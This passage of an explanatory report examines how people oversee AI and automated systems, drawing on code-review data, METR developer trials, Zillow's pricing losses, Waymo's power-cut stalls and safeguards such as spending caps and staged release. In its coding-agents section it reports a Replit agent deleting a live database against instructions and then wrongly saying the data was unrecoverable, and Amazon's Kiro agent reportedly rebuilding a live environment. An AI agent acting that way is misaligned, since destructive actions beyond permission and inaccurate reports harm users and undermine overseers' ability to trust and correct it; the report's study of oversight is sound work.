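The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers undo a change only if they notice a fault and decide not to patch it instead. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, and developers notice and undo half of them. If less careful review then lets the faulty share rise to 8%, but developers notice and undo only a quarter of those, they still undo 2% of all changes. Research by He and colleagues also found no clear increase in bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They note that neither measure captures service failures or code that slowly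 becomes harder to maintain.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether work done with AI gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the projects of 224 AI developers and organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI's work. But among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

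Review can also be lightest where it would seem most useful. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. Joint work by people with little history in a project got through faster and with less scrutiny than work by its core members.

### Trials of developers and customer-support staff

In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys about time saved.

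That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

METR believes the tools had improved, but it calls the new figures very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI probably saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

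Some of this selection affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The slowdown measured in that trial is therefore a poor guide to current tools, and the second trial did not produce an equally clear estimate.

AI brought a clearer gain in customer support, where many of the tasks are standardised. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers about 5,000 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to use them. Workers resolved about 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced gained very little. The number of problems resolved is a much closer measure of value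 than the number of lines of code written, so this modest figure is more informative than many of the larger ones.

None of these studies measures unfamiliar work separately or compares the same tasks before and after a tool or rule changed. The closest comparison is in He and colleagues' data, where developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in code collections created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones. The 12% gain could be due to chance. Old code may be less familiar to a model, but it also uses older technology and may be harder for everyone.

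### Zillow's house purchases

Evidence about changed conditions comes mainly from individual cases, which can show how a failure happened but not how common such failures are. In 2018, the American property company Zillow began buying houses for cash to renovate and resell. It relied on a pricing model, not an agent, to forecast what each house would sell for three to six months later.

On an earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) said it had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on its houses. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. The pandemic had briefly frozen the housing market and then driven prices up faster than ever. Zillow had tested its plan on historical data and in many simulations, but its forecasts missed in both directions by much more than it had thought possible.

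In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote off about $304 million on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy.

Buying quickly made Zillow's pricing errors worse. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. It therefore added more than 6,600 houses to its stock before it could learn from their sale prices whether it had paid too much.

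The model may not be the only cause. Investors who sued Zillow allege that managers raised the model's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, according to court orders that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court. On a $400,000 house, 7% would be $28,000, compared with $8,000 for two percentage points. The investors also allege that Zillow cut what it paid building contractors and that many then turned down work, so unrenovated houses piled up.

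*Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company agreed to settle in October 2026, subject to court approval. A settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations are true, so it is still unclear how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how much from people overriding them.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in the city that day, but so many requests arrived together that staff fell behind, and some taxis waited in the street for an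 answer.

During the December power outage in San Francisco, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, uses the company's data to report nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

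The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called it 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so staff who handled each car separately might not have been able to clear the street.

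The cars could mostly handle traffic lights that had lost power. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and blamed an "operational management failure". Waymo says its confirmation rule dated from its early days and had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule apparently became a problem only with many more cars and a much larger power cut.

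Waymo can now alert all its cars to a regional power cut, so they don't need to request confirmation at each dark traffic light. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check and makes the whole fleet depend on one message being right. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge how well it would cope with a surge in requests with a different cause.

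### Coding agents in live systems

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating live databases from those that agents use during development, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

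In another case, in December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one region. The Financial Times later reported, citing Amazon employees, that the company's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt the environment the service ran in. Amazon instead blamed human error, saying that somebody had set the access permissions wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

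Both explanations of the Amazon failure could be right, because a bad action that an agent chooses does no harm if the agent lacks permission to carry it out. Neither case shows whether unfamiliar conditions led to the agent's mistake. In both, the company responded by limiting what an agent or its user could do to a live system.

### Why people miss the failures that matter

An agent that correctly judges when to ask for help can still overwhelm the people it asks. Suppose the invoice agent usually hands over 20 doubtful invoices a day, and an accountant has time for 60, three times as many. A new tax rule then affects half of the day's 1,000 invoices, and the agent correctly hands over all 500. By evening, 440 are still waiting, which is more than a week's work, and another 500 arrive the next morning. A week's delay may be harmless for invoices, but Waymo's cars were stopped in the road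 while they waited for help.

People also get worse at spotting mistakes when mistakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing an invoice is a different task, but the same problem seems likely. An accountant who has seen few errors for months will still expect very few on the first day after a change.

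Approval rates alone don't show whether people are paying attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. They could be approving without reading, or 93% of the requests could have been fine. Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users let the agent act without asking in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of attention, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions either group missed.

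A company can measure missed errors directly by planting known ones. If it adds 50 wrong invoices to a month's reviews and the accountant catches 30, the catch rate is about 60%. The planted errors have to include wrong values that look normal, or the measured rate will be too high.

Over time, people may also lose the skill they need to step in, as Catalini and colleagues' model assumes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. In the customer-support study, by contrast, workers who had used the assistant stayed faster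 than before even during outages. Those workers had seen good answers while still handling every conversation themselves. An accountant who sees only the invoices that the agent hands over gets much less practice with ordinary ones, and may find it harder to recognise what is odd about those handed over.

### Limits that don't depend on constant attention

Some forms of oversight limit the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices it right away. The evidence for them is mostly cases like these and simple arithmetic, since none of the studies above compares them in a controlled trial.

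The case for reversible actions is the clearest. Lemkin got his data back because a copy existed, whereas Zillow couldn't return thousands of houses. Somebody must still notice the mistake in time and know that it can be reversed, and the Replit agent was wrong about whether it could be. Limits on access prevent the action in the first place. They suit actions that an agent rarely needs, such as deleting a live database, but the invoice agent can't do its job without being able to send money.

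A spending limit can cap the loss from actions the agent does need. If the company lets the invoice agent send only 100 payments before somebody checks them against the bank statement and the suppliers' records, an unfamiliar day costs about $17,600 instead of $176,000. The limit has to apply to the total, because a cap on each payment wouldn't stop a thousand small errors. Zillow's losses suggest the limit should also count commitments, such as houses under contract, and rise only as results come in.

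With staged release, a company gives a new agent or a new version a small share of the work first. This can reveal mistakes while they affect little of the work, but only those that occur during the trial period. A small trial also doesn't show whether staff can handle a surge in requests. In Waymo's case, a few cars in a small power cut would have sent only a few requests, and staff would have answered them promptly. To test how staff handle a surge, a company has to simulate one.

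Random sampling, such as the daily check of 50 payments in the invoice example, covers periods when nobody suspects a problem. It also gives the accountant regular practice on ordinary invoices, which reviewing only the agent's doubtful cases would not. At He and colleagues' company, checking a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed could have shown whether the rate of reversions stayed flat because quality had held up or because people had stopped noticing faults.
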